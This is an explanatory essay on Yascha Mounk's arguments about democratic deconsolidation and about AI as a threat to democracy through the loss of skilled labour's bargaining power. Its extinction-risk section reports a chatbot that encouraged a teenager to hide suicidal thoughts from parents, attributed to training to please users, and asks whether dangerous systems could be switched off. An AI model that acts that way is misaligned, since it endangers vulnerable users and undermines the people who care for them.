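# Yascha Mounk on AI, democracy and political power

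## Mounk's earlier thesis: how established democracies can weaken

Yascha Mounk is a German-born political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies why citizens of rich, long-established democracies turn away from them. He became widely known through two articles he wrote with the political scientist Roberto Stefan Foa in 2016 and 2017, and he broadened their argument in his book *The People vs. Democracy* (2018). He also hosts a podcast, The Good Fight. Since 2025 he has written about artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to political freedom, the subject of his book *The Dispensable Human*, due in May 2027.

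Mounk's argument about AI depends on his earlier thesis that established democracies can weaken. If prosperity and a long habit of democracy were enough to keep a democracy safe, a new technology would be unlikely to undo it. In 2016 most political scientists believed that these were enough, and had good evidence for that belief.

A liberal democracy combines popular rule with individual rights and the rule of law. Political scientists call it consolidated when people accept it so widely that its collapse looks very unlikely. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, two scholars of regime change, describe such a democracy as "the only game in town".

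Much of the confidence that rich democracies will last goes back to *Modernization* (1997), in which Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi classified the regimes of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and compared them with income per head. Income was a very good predictor of whether a democracy would last, but a poor one of when a dictatorship would fall. Below $1,000 a head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, a democracy had a one-in-eight chance of collapsing each year. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the risk was about 6%. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, which had an income per head of $6,055, roughly a third of the American level in 1990. Thirty-two democracies survived a combined 736 years above that income, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones fell.

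Przeworski and Limongi suggested that wealth protects a democracy by making the fight over income less intense. A faction that seizes power can take everything instead of a share, but the extra is worth less to people who already live well, and a rich country needs longer to recover from what the fighting destroys. They thought this explanation plausible but hard to prove. The lack of proof matters because a correlation from 1950 to 1990 doesn't show whether the protection comes from wealth itself or from something that usually came with it. If it comes from something else, a country could stay rich and lose the protection.

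### The case for deconsolidation

In *The Democratic Disconnect* (2016), Foa and Mounk proposed measuring democratic consolidation instead of assuming it. They set three tests: how strongly citizens support democracy as a system of government, how weak antisystem parties and movements are, and how far political players accept the democratic rules. A country that once passed these tests can later fail them, and they coined the term "democratic deconsolidation" for this process.

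Their evidence mostly concerned the first test. It came from rounds of the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national opinion surveys, held between 1995 and 2014. Interviewers asked people to rate how important it was to them to live in a democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among Americans, 72% of those born before the Second World War chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. In the Netherlands, 55% of the older group chose 10, compared with one in three of the younger group.

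Older and younger people may always have differed in this way, so Foa and Mounk also compared young people at different dates. In 1995, 16% of Americans in their late teens or early twenties called democracy a bad way to run the country. In 2011, 24% of that age group did. About 20% of Americans born in the 1970s held that view by the later survey, so the earlier group had not grown more favorable to democracy with age. Among young Europeans, the share rose from 8% to 13%.

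Support for military government grew even more. One in sixteen Americans thought army rule was a good thing in 1995, and one in six did by the latest survey. When asked whether the army may take over from an incompetent government, 43% of older Americans rejected the idea, compared with 19% of millennials. In Europe the figures were 53% and 36%. The most startling rise was among rich Americans born since 1970, whose approval of army rule went from 6% to 35%. That figure should be treated with caution, because the American surveys reached only 1,172 upper-income people of all ages over the whole period, so few respondents in any single year were both young and rich.

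In the second article, *The Signs of Deconsolidation* (2017), Foa and Mounk argued that such attitudes could serve as an early warning because they might reveal how long a country will stay democratic. Standard indices, such as those of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, measure how democratic a country is now. Their main example was Venezuela, a two-party democracy with decades of peaceful elections, which Freedom House rated as free in the 1980s. Yet in 1995, three years before Hugo Chávez won the presidency, 22.5% of Venezuelans told pollsters they would prefer an authoritarian government and 81.3% said they would welcome a strongman. The government jailed critics and muzzled the press both under Chávez and after him.

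Poland was the other, weaker example. The share of Poles who thought democracy a bad system was high for the European Union but barely rose, from 15.7% in 2005 to 16.6% in 2012. Foa and Mounk had also picked both countries knowing how things had turned out there, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet tested systematically whether deconsolidation predicts decline.

### The dispute over the numbers

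The figure of 72% against 30% spread most widely, through a chart in the New York Times, and was the first to be criticised. Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, pointed out in The Monkey Cage's *That viral graph about millennials' declining support for democracy* (2016) that the chart counted only people who answered 10. Someone who answered 9 therefore looked no more committed than someone who answered 1, and fewer than 1% of people had called democracy "not at all important". When he plotted average scores instead, young people still scored lower, but only slightly.

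A note to the 2016 article helps test this objection, because in it Foa and Mounk counted answers of 9 and 10 together. The share of Americans giving those answers still falls by half, from 85% of those born in the 1930s to 43% of those born since the 1980s. Among Europeans it falls from 68% to 59%. The choice of cut-off therefore made Europe look far worse than it was, but made much less difference to the American result.

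In April 2017 the *Journal of Democracy*, which had published both articles, put three longer critiques on its website with a reply. In this *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"* (2017), Voeten followed the same countries over time and found that support for democracy and for its alternatives had barely changed in the established Western democracies in two decades. Young people were slightly less supportive of democracy than older people, but that had also been true in the mid-1990s. The United States was the exception, and even there he urged caution, since only 19 people under 35 in the 2011 survey had called army rule "very good". He also noted that older Americans had lost the most confidence in Congress.

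Pippa Norris of Harvard, in the same exchange (2017), widened the comparison to 24 prosperous democracies. Younger generations were less approving than older ones of a democratic system as a way to govern in 12 of them, including all the English-speaking ones. On the 1-to-10 question, younger generations gave lower ratings in 18. Because surveys in 1995 and 1999 had shown a similar age gap among Americans, she read the gap as a life-cycle effect, meaning that people warm to democracy as they grow older.

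The third critique disputed both the size of the decline and the meaning of the answers. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel (2017) calculated that average support for democracy in seven democracies had fallen only from 81% to 77%, and that differences between birth cohorts explained 0.9% of the variation between individuals. They then divided democracy's supporters by their views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Supporters with illiberal views outnumbered those with liberal views by 36% to 25% in the oldest cohort, but liberals led by 45% to 15% in the youngest. On this reading, the lost support mattered little because it came from people with illiberal views. But tolerance in private life is an indirect measure of whether someone would defend a court or a newspaper against a popular government, even if, as Alexander and Welzel showed, the two tend to go together across countries.

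In their 2017 reply, Foa and Mounk accepted that countries differed but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the theory of consolidation ruled out such erosion anywhere, so finding it in half of the supposedly safe democracies was enough to put the theory in doubt. They added that in most countries the young had grown critical of democracy faster than people over 65 had. They also had a good answer to Voeten's point that democracy remained by far the most popular system. They said it had remained so in Turkey too, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was consolidating autocratic rule.

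The reply works against the view that democratic consolidation is permanent, but less well as a defence of the early warning. Foa and Mounk now proposed a danger threshold, observing that countries where more than 20% of people view democracy negatively have been highly susceptible to authoritarian movements. Poland had been below that threshold, at 16.6%.

### What later surveys add

Later work on the United States has mostly supported Foa and Mounk. In *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* (2023), Christopher Claassen and Pedro Magalhães pooled 12 national surveys from 1995 to 2019 and tried to separate the effects of age, generation and survey year. No method can do this completely, since a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth, but they found little sign that Americans become more supportive of democracy as they age. Each generation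 born after the 1940s supported democracy less than the one before. The share of Americans who rejected having a strong leader who can ignore Congress and elections fell from 75% in 1995 to 62% in 2017. The other large rich democracies had no comparable decline.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the original claim. Millennials are not a special case, because the decline began with their parents' generation. The gap between generations is also smaller than the famous chart implied. On one of the questions Claassen and Magalhães used, more than 80% of the oldest Americans agreed that democracy is the best form of government, compared with less than 70% of those born in the 1970s and 1980s. The trend may not be steady either. A later American survey described by Good Authority, a political science site, found less support for a strong leader than in the 1990s and 2000s, and less among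 the young than among their elders.

Rainer Kotschy and Uwe Sunde, in *Does Demography Determine Democratic Attitudes* (2022), found that support for democracy across the West both rises with age and is lower in more recent generations. *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect* (2026), by De Simone, Martini and colleagues, is the most thorough recent study of Europe, and it points to stability. In the eight countries it examined between 1996 and 2022, on average 91.9% of people approved of democracy, with no clear decline. Attitudes differed more consistently by education than by age. Young people were less drawn to a strong leader than older people in Belgium and France, but more drawn to one in Britain, by about 11 percentage points in 2022.

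Polls of young people alone give a gloomier impression. In a seven-country YouGov survey reported in Polskie Radio's *Young Europeans' faith in democracy falters, poll shows* (2025), 57% of people aged 16 to 26 preferred democracy to other systems, with national figures ranging from 71% in Germany to 48% in Poland. Peter Levine reports in *Americans' pride in democracy, by generation* that 35% of US adults under 30 were neutral on whether democracy is the best form of government and 12% disagreed. Neither result by itself shows that a generation has changed.

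There is therefore good evidence of a generational decline in the United States, but not of a general decline across Europe. De Simone and colleagues also found that more than one European in five approved of a strong leader unchecked by parliament, in countries where nearly everybody approved of democracy, so many people must have approved of both. Neither side of the debate had focused on this.

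### Democracy without rights, rights without democracy

*The People vs. Democracy* offers an explanation for that combination. Mounk treats liberal democracy as two things that happened to come together historically: democracy, which turns popular views into public policy, and liberalism, which protects individual rights and the rule of law, against the majority if necessary. A voter can therefore want popular views to become policy but resent those protections.

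Mounk uses the term "illiberal democracy" for a system in which an elected government follows the majority and overrides courts, the press or unpopular minorities. Populists, as he defines them, push in this direction because they claim to be the only true representatives of the people and so see no reason to tolerate a judge who stands in their way. In the reverse case, which he calls "undemocratic liberalism", rights are secure and elections regular, but voting changes little because central banks, courts, regulators and international treaties have taken so many questions out of voters' hands, and money has so much influence on the rest. Mounk thinks undemocratic liberalism contributes to illiberal democracy. He also sees no painless cure. In *The Undemocratic Dilemma* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2018), he argued that handing more decisions back to voters could weaken governments' capacity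 to deal with their most pressing problems.

Hungary both illustrates this scheme and poses a problem for it. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election freely, with enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone. Foa and Mounk recount that when it did, it removed checks on its power over the judiciary, the media and the supervision of elections. On Norris's 100-point version of the Freedom House ratings, Hungary fell from 100 in 2005 to 79 in 2016. Yet in 2008, before Fidesz won, 82.2% of Hungarians approved of democracy, according to De Simone and colleagues, although this was the lowest figure in the eight-country series.

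At first, the two parts separated much as Mounk describes, when a real majority used its power against the institutions that limited it. But free media and impartial election officials belong to both parts. Once a government controls them, it becomes harder to tell whether the people still support it, and for this reason Mounk expects illiberal democracies to slide towards dictatorship. The slide can stop, as it did in Poland, where the Law and Justice party took over the state broadcaster and undermined the constitutional court after 2015, but voters removed it from government in 2023.

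Mounk attributes the rise of populists in so many countries at once to changes in three conditions that held while democracy seemed stable. The first is rising living standards. The living standard of a typical American household doubled between 1935 and 1960 and again by 1985, but on his account it has hardly moved since. People who no longer expect to do better than their parents have less reason to trust the parties that govern them. The second is the power of a few broadcasters and newspapers to keep extreme views from a mass audience, which they lost with the spread of social media. The third is the dominance of one ethnic group, which was present as most stable democracies developed. Immigration and demands for equal treatment have made that dominance a source of open conflict over who belongs to the nation.

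These causes are harder to test than the survey trends, because all three changed over the same decades. The American evidence in Norris's critique favours the conflict over identity. Attitudes to moral and cultural change strongly predicted who voted for Donald Trump in 2016, even after she allowed for income, economic security and education, and his voters were disproportionately old. Foa and Mounk put more weight on the economy. In their reply, they showed that people in the longstanding democracies of Europe and North America tend to see their country as less democratic where pre-tax incomes are more unequal, though they offered this explanation only as a hypothesis. The two accounts may describe different people, since Norris was explaining votes for a populist, while Foa and Mounk were explaining a wider loss of faith in the system.

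## Mounk's case that AI is being underestimated

AI played no part in Mounk's 2018 account of why populists were winning. When he turned to it in 2025, he first complained that the press and the educated public were treating AI as one topic among many. His later argument about democracy depends on that complaint being fair, since a technology with small effects would leave the social basis of political freedom largely unchanged.

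He made the complaint at length on 31 July 2025, in an essay called *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. Its premise is that AI matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, a comparison he calls "conservative". Some upheavals, such as the French Revolution, surprise nearly everyone, but Mounk thinks anyone who saw the first factories in the north of England should have known that the world was about to change. He believes the coming upheaval from AI is just as visible now, and that AI could end material scarcity or make the human race obsolete.

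The essay gives this premise little direct support. The importance of steam power is obvious two centuries later, but people at the time had to distinguish it from inventions that came to nothing. Mounk mostly responds to opposing views. He uses the term "AI denialism" for articles that call AI incompetent, deny that it is intelligent, or expect it to have little effect on the economy.

### The charge of incompetence

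Mounk's main example is a New Yorker essay in which Jia Tolentino called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. He likens her to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and is proud of never having taken a train. He writes that anyone who tries the current chatbots will find that they rival all but the most gifted people in most fields, including translation, coding and medical diagnosis. He allows some exceptions, such as that chatbots tend to make up a quotation when they cannot find one the user half remembers.

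The essayist Freddie deBoer replied in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that hardly anybody thinks chatbots can do nothing. He objected to hallucinations, errors like the invented quotation. They come without warning and sound as confident as true statements, so somebody has to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved. As a trivial example, he described mixing up two contestants on an old television show and having ChatGPT confirm his false memory. He thinks the risk is too high at any error rate for an urgent medical decision or a major stock trade.

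That standard is stricter than the one people have to meet. Doctors and traders also make unpredictable mistakes, and their employers manage with second opinions and limits. The important questions are how often AI errs and how much effort it takes to catch the errors. Mounk and deBoer disagreed about whether hallucinations were getting worse, and neither gave figures. deBoer wrote that they were worsening as models grew more powerful. In November 2025, in the podcast episode *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Mounk said that they had become much less pronounced over about eighteen months but had not disappeared.

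### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Bender and her colleagues argued that such a model strings together plausible words without understanding them.

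Mounk accepts that chatbots work by prediction, but argues that if a machine does in seconds what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change however the machine does it. This answer is enough for his purposes, because a translator who loses work to a chatbot is no better off if the chatbot doesn't understand French. deBoer objected that pointing to what models can do doesn't refute a theory of how they work. But anyone can test that theory, because if models only mimic, they should fail at problems unlike those in the text they learned from.

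Mounk also makes the bolder claim that human intelligence may itself rest on pattern matching, in which case working like a parrot would make AI more like people. He had been more careful in an earlier essay, *15 Observations About Artificial Intelligence* (29 January 2025), where he called it naive to think that "our brains are simply wet GPTs".

He returned to the idea in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode of October 2025. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, rejected the parrot label. A table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and", he said, but predicting the first word of a good answer requires understanding the question. He was less sure how closely the brain resembles these models, which he called "a huge open question". Both seem to learn by strengthening and weakening connections, but nobody knows how the brain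 works out which ones to change. The largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, while a person has around a hundred trillion connections and lives for only about two billion seconds. Mounk's claim may turn out to be true, but the science doesn't yet support it.

Mounk uses chess as an illustration. In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, whom Mounk calls the best player in history up to then, by calculating millions of possible positions. Mounk writes that a chatbot instead draws on past games to predict which move feels right, which is closer to how Kasparov plays. This is broadly correct, although a language model doesn't look games up when it plays, because training leaves only traces of them in its numerical settings.

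But Mounk also writes that today's chatbots "vastly outperform Deep Blue", which was wrong about chess in 2025. deBoer pointed out that ChatGPT had just lost badly to a video game console from 1978. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes AI is likely to kill everyone, told Mounk that ChatGPT is in some ways "dumber" than specialised chess programs. Some of those programs also combine intuition and calculation. Hinton explained that in AlphaZero one neural network judges positions, another suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations corrects both. Human players calculate too, so the contrast between Deep Blue and Kasparov is less sharp than Mounk's argument requires.

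Mounk later had Claude write an academic paper in political theory, partly to disprove the parrot theory. Mathew Ingram quotes Mounk's essay about the experiment in *The humanities are about to be automated*. Claude's output included a joke that "stochastic parrot" might be a compliment in this field, since the discipline consists of recombining what Tocqueville and Mill already said. This is a real weakness in the test, because a good mimic would do well in a field that rewards recombination.

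### Why large gains might come late

Mounk concedes that by mid-2025 most office work had gone on as before and the promised productivity gains had not arrived. Some observers concluded that AI was a bubble like the dot-com boom. He accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. The dot-com bubble burst in March 2000, yet 25 years later the NASDAQ, a stock index heavy in technology companies, stood four times higher than before the crash.

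The index took about fifteen years to regain its peak, a long time for what Mounk calls a "temporary downturn". He also chose his example knowing how it had turned out. deBoer's counterexample was the Human Genome Project, which many people expected to transform medicine within their lifetimes and which, in his view, had underwhelming results. These two examples are weak evidence about AI.

Mounk's explanation of the delay is better. A new technology raises productivity only if firms reorganise to use it. Small improvements usually come from companies already in the industry, which design them to fit existing processes, so they spread quickly. A technology that could change many industries at once usually comes from outside them, and firms have to reorganise much more before they benefit.

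Mounk uses medicine as an example. He writes that, according to studies, AI matches the most skilled doctors at many key tasks, such as interpreting complicated test results, yet medical practice has changed little. He blames strict regulation and the power of a profession that has every incentive to avoid being replaced. Hospitals may also hold back because they cannot yet trust the output, as deBoer's point about hallucinations suggests. If Mounk is right, AI use should spread wherever the rules loosen, but looser rules won't help much if the problem is reliability.

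Without a date, the argument from slow adoption can be used to excuse any delay. It also doesn't separate Mounk from his more moderate opponents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general technologies did, and stress that "normal" does not mean mundane. They too expect institutions to slow AI down, but they find this reassuring. Mounk compares the obstacles to a dam that will not hold forever. He also expects capable robots to threaten manual jobs, and he doubts that new kinds of work will replace what is lost.

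In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, released on 5 December 2026, Mounk described another reason people give for not worrying. He said that some people concerned about AI's water use feel guilty about using a chatbot, while others conclude that the world will run out of water before AI can transform anything, and so dismiss job losses and extinction as science fiction.

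His guest, the writer Andy Masley, estimated that it would take thousands of chatbot questions a day to raise a person's water footprint by 1%. This addresses guilt about using chatbots better than it addresses the prediction that AI's growth will be limited, because such a limit would depend on the industry's total demand. That includes demand from AI agents, which Masley said use far more energy than single questions.

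### Slowing progress and DeepSeek

The January essay dealt with another common argument, that progress in AI was running out. Mounk began by saying that he did "not in any way pretend to be a technical expert". He granted that in the previous year larger models, trained on more data with more computing power, had improved less than optimists expected. But he could judge student essays, and by that standard he saw rapid progress. He thought the model behind the first ChatGPT would have earned a B or B+ in a humanities course, while the newest models would get an A- or an A, partly because of grade inflation. He also expected that when one method stopped working, AI companies would find another.

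His evidence for that was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just sent American technology shares down. Mounk gave two reasons why it was cheaper to build and run. He was right that its model activates only the parts most relevant to each piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts, which predates the company. He was wrong that it analyses whole phrases or sentences while other models use words or parts of words. Like its rivals, it processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its engineers did train it to predict more than one token ahead, which may be what he had in mind.

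Mounk discloses in a footnote that, because he was no expert, he had asked DeepSeek to check his draft of the passage and make it more precise. The draft contained the mistake about phrases, and DeepSeek's revision kept it in more technical language. The error doesn't damage Mounk's broader point that there was room for new methods, but it is a good example of what deBoer complained about, a confident answer to someone who could not tell that it was wrong.

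In November, Soares corrected a smaller slip by Mounk, who had described language models as learning to predict the next letter. Soares said they predict tokens, and that further stages of training reward them for pleasing users and solving problems. Mounk could have used the point about further training against the parrot theory, since it means that imitating text is only part of what today's models learn to do.

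### The risk of extinction

People who discuss AI risk use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, usually human extinction or permanent loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. These estimates are not based on a record of comparable events, and another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), quotes the objection that they are only gut feelings. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

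In January 2025 Mounk wrote that p(doom) "may not be very high; but nor is it extremely low", though he has not put a number on it in these essays and conversations. He gave three reasons: the best models were starting to rival human intelligence, robotics was advancing quickly, and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers or users intend, was far from solved.

A paywall cuts off the Hinton episode before the discussion of risks, so the public part doesn't show whether his view had changed by October. In the Soares episode, also partly behind a paywall, Soares argued that AI systems are grown through training, not designed line by line, and so acquire drives that nobody intended. He cited a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from their parents. Mounk called the case terrible but saw no hidden drive in it. He thought the model's training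 to please the user had conflicted with its training to obey safety rules. He also asked why people could not switch off a dangerous system in time, and how Soares could be so certain about something "so speculative".

Mounk called one of Soares's arguments "really compelling": humans began with bare hands and ended up with nuclear weapons, so a greater intelligence might also find ways to act on the physical world. He said this should make people very worried, especially once AI controls capable robots. Yet in a later episode, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he described Soares as too pessimistic about annihilation and, oddly, too optimistic that governments would prevent it. Mounk's overall estimate seems to have changed little since January 2025, while his reasons have become more specific.

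### Overrating one's own time

deBoer's broadest criticism applies to the whole essay. People naturally feel that they live at the turning point of history, he argues, and nearly all who have thought so were wrong. His examples run from early Christians to the Jacobins. In an earlier essay, *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he had predicted that people in 25, 50 or 500 years would almost certainly not look back on the early twenty-first century as a key moment. The safest bet, he says, is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He also guessed that Mounk had chatbots do most of his writing, and added a correction after Mounk objected.

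Mounk had raised the same problem six months before the essay deBoer attacked. He called it "chronocentrism", the false belief that one's own era has outsized importance, and said that predictions of humanity's end might well be another case of it. When he returned to the problem with Mallaby, he said that it would be easy to ridicule the fear of AI by citing history, but that nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI are so much more powerful than earlier tools that "this time it may actually be different".

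The long record of false alarms is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it cannot settle whether AI is another one, because some periods really were turning points. deBoer agrees that the car, electric light and the fall in maternal deaths changed the world in ways people could see at the time, and he allows that language models may do the same one day. He wants to see the changes instead of hearing that they are coming. That is a fair test of AI's effects, but whether AI has become more capable is a separate question, and by late 2026 the evidence on it was clearer.

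### The evidence of 2026

Mounk was largely right about what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, critics accused him of believing company hype. Yet progress outpaced even his own forecasts for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue.

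The research group Epoch AI, however, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on a test of computer hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters followed the field closely, and their accuracy for 2025 suggests that much of the surprise Todd describes came in 2026.

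Mathematics is also the best test of the parrot theory, because a model cannot copy the proof of an open problem from its training text. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. DeBoer's claim that these systems cannot reason, however "reasoning" is defined, is no longer useful for predicting which problems they will fail to solve.

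Such results don't measure how much AI adds to the economy. A model that can disprove a conjecture may still add little to a firm's output. Mounk would expect this if the firm had not reorganised to use the model, and deBoer would expect it if staff had to check everything the model produced.

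## Why Mounk thinks the loss of skilled work would weaken democracy

AI would weaken democracy in the way Mounk fears only if it made so many skilled people unnecessary that they lost their influence over whoever governs them. Solving hard problems would not be enough. Mounk makes this case in *The Dispensable Human*, which comes out on 18 May 2027. Until then, readers have only the publisher's description and what he has said on his podcast.

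According to Penguin Random House, Mounk argues that AI threatens many kinds of knowledge work at once, on an unprecedented scale. In his account, the scarcity of skilled labour created the heart of the middle class, and elites shared power because they needed to win that class over by giving it a stake in the system. A weaker middle class therefore means a weaker democracy. The publisher adds that lost status would also weaken democracy, because people get an identity and a community from their professions, and as entry to the professions narrows there will be "many more frustrated aspirants".

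The description gives no evidence for these steps. Mounk explained more of his reasoning in *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*. He said that democracies tend to emerge when rulers need an educated middle class as a source of revenue, because people who pay for the state can demand a say in it. A king who lives off oil has no such need, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is not a democracy. Political scientists call this the resource curse, and Mounk thinks AI could have a similar effect. Citizens would have less bargaining power because people at the top would depend less on them for taxes and skills, and also for soldiers if drones and robots took over security, which he admitted still feels "a bit science fiction".

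### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Economists usually respond to fears about AI and jobs by pointing to history. The printing press put scribes out of work, but new occupations appeared and mass unemployment did not follow. In his essay on AI denialism, Mounk accepted that this argument had been right every time so far. He compared the economists who rely on it to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population growth described history well until his own time but was badly wrong about what came afterwards.

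The comparison shows that an old pattern can end, but to show that this one is ending, Mounk has to say what has changed. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal* (March 2026), Mounk told his guest, an MIT labour economist, that people who lost work to earlier machines could draw on a "reservoir" of mental tasks that no machine could do. AI may be the first machine able to do them all. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho gives similar reasons to think AI could differ from earlier automation, and adds that firms can scale it up worldwide.

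Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics made the economists' case in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026). He argued that a job is a bundle of tasks and that automating some of them rarely removes the whole job. Radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans, and demand for them has never been higher, even though Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that nobody should train as one any more. Lower prices can also increase demand so much that an industry needs more people. And if AI does 99 out of 100 tasks, whoever does the last one becomes scarce and can charge more for it.

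Mounk replied that this depends on how many people can do the last task. By his figure, about 5% of working men worldwide earn their living as drivers. If ten people with rare expertise can supervise all the self-driving cars, only those ten will get rich. If the work needs a thousand supervisors and a million people are qualified, employers can pay very little. This is his best answer to the economists, because his political argument depends on how widely bargaining power is shared, and a country can have plenty of jobs while few workers have bargaining power.

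The argument doesn't depend on mass unemployment either. Mounk asked Garicano to imagine demand for white-collar work falling by 25% or 30% over ten or twenty years, so slowly that people never organise against it. In August 2026 he told the economist Daron Acemoglu that losing even 15% or 20% of jobs would be far worse than past slumps that caused political disasters. People without work would also compete for the remaining jobs, weakening those who still had one. Acemoglu said that a loss of 5% could be disastrous if the remaining jobs were bad. He said that after 1980 many Americans had gone from jobs paying $40 or $45 an hour in today's money to insecure ones paying $15 or $20.

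### What the employment figures show

Nothing on that scale has happened yet. In April, Garicano knew of no large fall in employment among translators, customer service agents or programmers, though Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found early signs of a fall among junior staff in the jobs most exposed to AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, notes that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above the general rate in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. It also cites a survey in which economists expected American unemployment to be only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

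Customer service is a harder test because chatbots can already do much of the work. The United States has about 3.5 million customer service representatives, and Acemoglu told Mounk that he expects them to lose their jobs eventually. Garicano says that companies have so far let some representatives go and rehired some for different work.

Workers can also lose bargaining power while they keep their jobs. In controlled trials that Garicano described, AI brought the most junior customer support agents close to the level of senior ones. That helps beginners but makes experienced staff easier to replace. Autor gave Mounk the example of taxi drivers, who used to need to know the routes as well as how to drive. Ride-hailing apps made knowing the routes unnecessary, so many more people could do the work and established drivers faced new competition. The evidence is thinner for the professionals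 the publisher's description refers to than for drivers and support agents. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that models of which occupations are vulnerable to AI differ widely.

Mounk thinks the calm means little. He built a translation tool with Claude and found it better than 90% of the professional translators he had worked with, but publishers still hire human translators because nobody wants to be the first to fire them. He told Garicano to come back in fifteen years and see whether translators still had their jobs. That is a long wait, but it sets a date for checking his claim, which his general argument from slow adoption does not.

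### Why elites shared power

Acemoglu agreed "one hundred percent" when Mounk said that scarce labour and competition for workers had created the middle class. But they were discussing the decades after the Second World War, when firms had to hire more people to make more cars and fridges, and unions and governments made sure the workers were paid properly. Many of those workers had no degree, whereas the publisher's description concerns highly skilled people. Acemoglu also pointed out that the early Industrial Revolution did not make labour scarce, since five-year-olds were sent to work in the mines.

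By the time this broad middle class existed, most Western countries had already given nearly all adults the vote, so the need to co-opt it cannot explain why elites first shared power. An older and much smaller middle class fits the dates better. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many property-owning men in the towns and to very few workers. Scarce labour may have helped to keep democracy stable later, but that does not explain how democracy began.

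Even the 1832 extension of the vote has another explanation. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolution. People who could revolt now but perhaps not later had reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, and the vote made that promise believable. On this account, citizens have power because they can revolt, and people without jobs can do that too. AI would then threaten democracy mainly by letting rulers put down a revolt without relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Mounk treats this possibility as secondary, but it is the most important part of his argument if Acemoglu and Robinson are right.

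Other scholars give the middle class a smaller role. Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992) that organised workers pushed most consistently for democracy, while middle-class people often lost interest once they had the vote themselves. Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026) similarly criticises Acemoglu's latest book for saying too little about class, war and the organisation of workers. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a study of democratisation since 1800, Daniel Treisman found that in about two-thirds of cases rulers lost their grip on power through errors rather than choosing to share it.

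Mounk's account therefore describes one way democracies have emerged, and probably not the most common one. The loss of bargaining power could still matter, but his account cannot support a general rule that democracy rises and falls with the middle class.

### Does democracy still need what produced it?

Even if the co-optation account is right about the past, democracy might survive without the conditions that produced it, because it creates its own supports, such as parties, courts and the habit of voting. Przeworski and Limongi found that income predicts the survival of democracies much better than the fall of dictatorships, which suggests that the two have different causes. India has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence, although for decades it had only a small middle class.

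Citizens of a democracy can also use their votes before they lose their economic importance. Autor told Mounk that people need not lose their work to machines as horses lost theirs to the engine, because people are more adaptable, own some of the machines, and can vote. But he called the threat to democracy his biggest concern about AI and the labour market. Most people now contribute to the state through work and taxes and also make claims on it, for pensions or schooling. If their labour lost its value, they would still make those claims but would no longer contribute.

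An invented example, not Mounk's, illustrates what people would lose. A country has ten million adults and gets nearly all its tax revenue from five AI firms of equal size. Hardly any of the adults have jobs, but the government pays each of them $40,000 a year, or $400 billion in total, so hardly any are poor.

The payment restores workers' income but not their bargaining power over the government, which passes to the firms. When the government relied on taxes on wages, a strike by a tenth of the workforce would have cut its revenue by roughly a tenth for as long as the strike lasted. Now a protest by a tenth of the population costs the government almost nothing, while a single firm that moves abroad takes a fifth of the budget with it.

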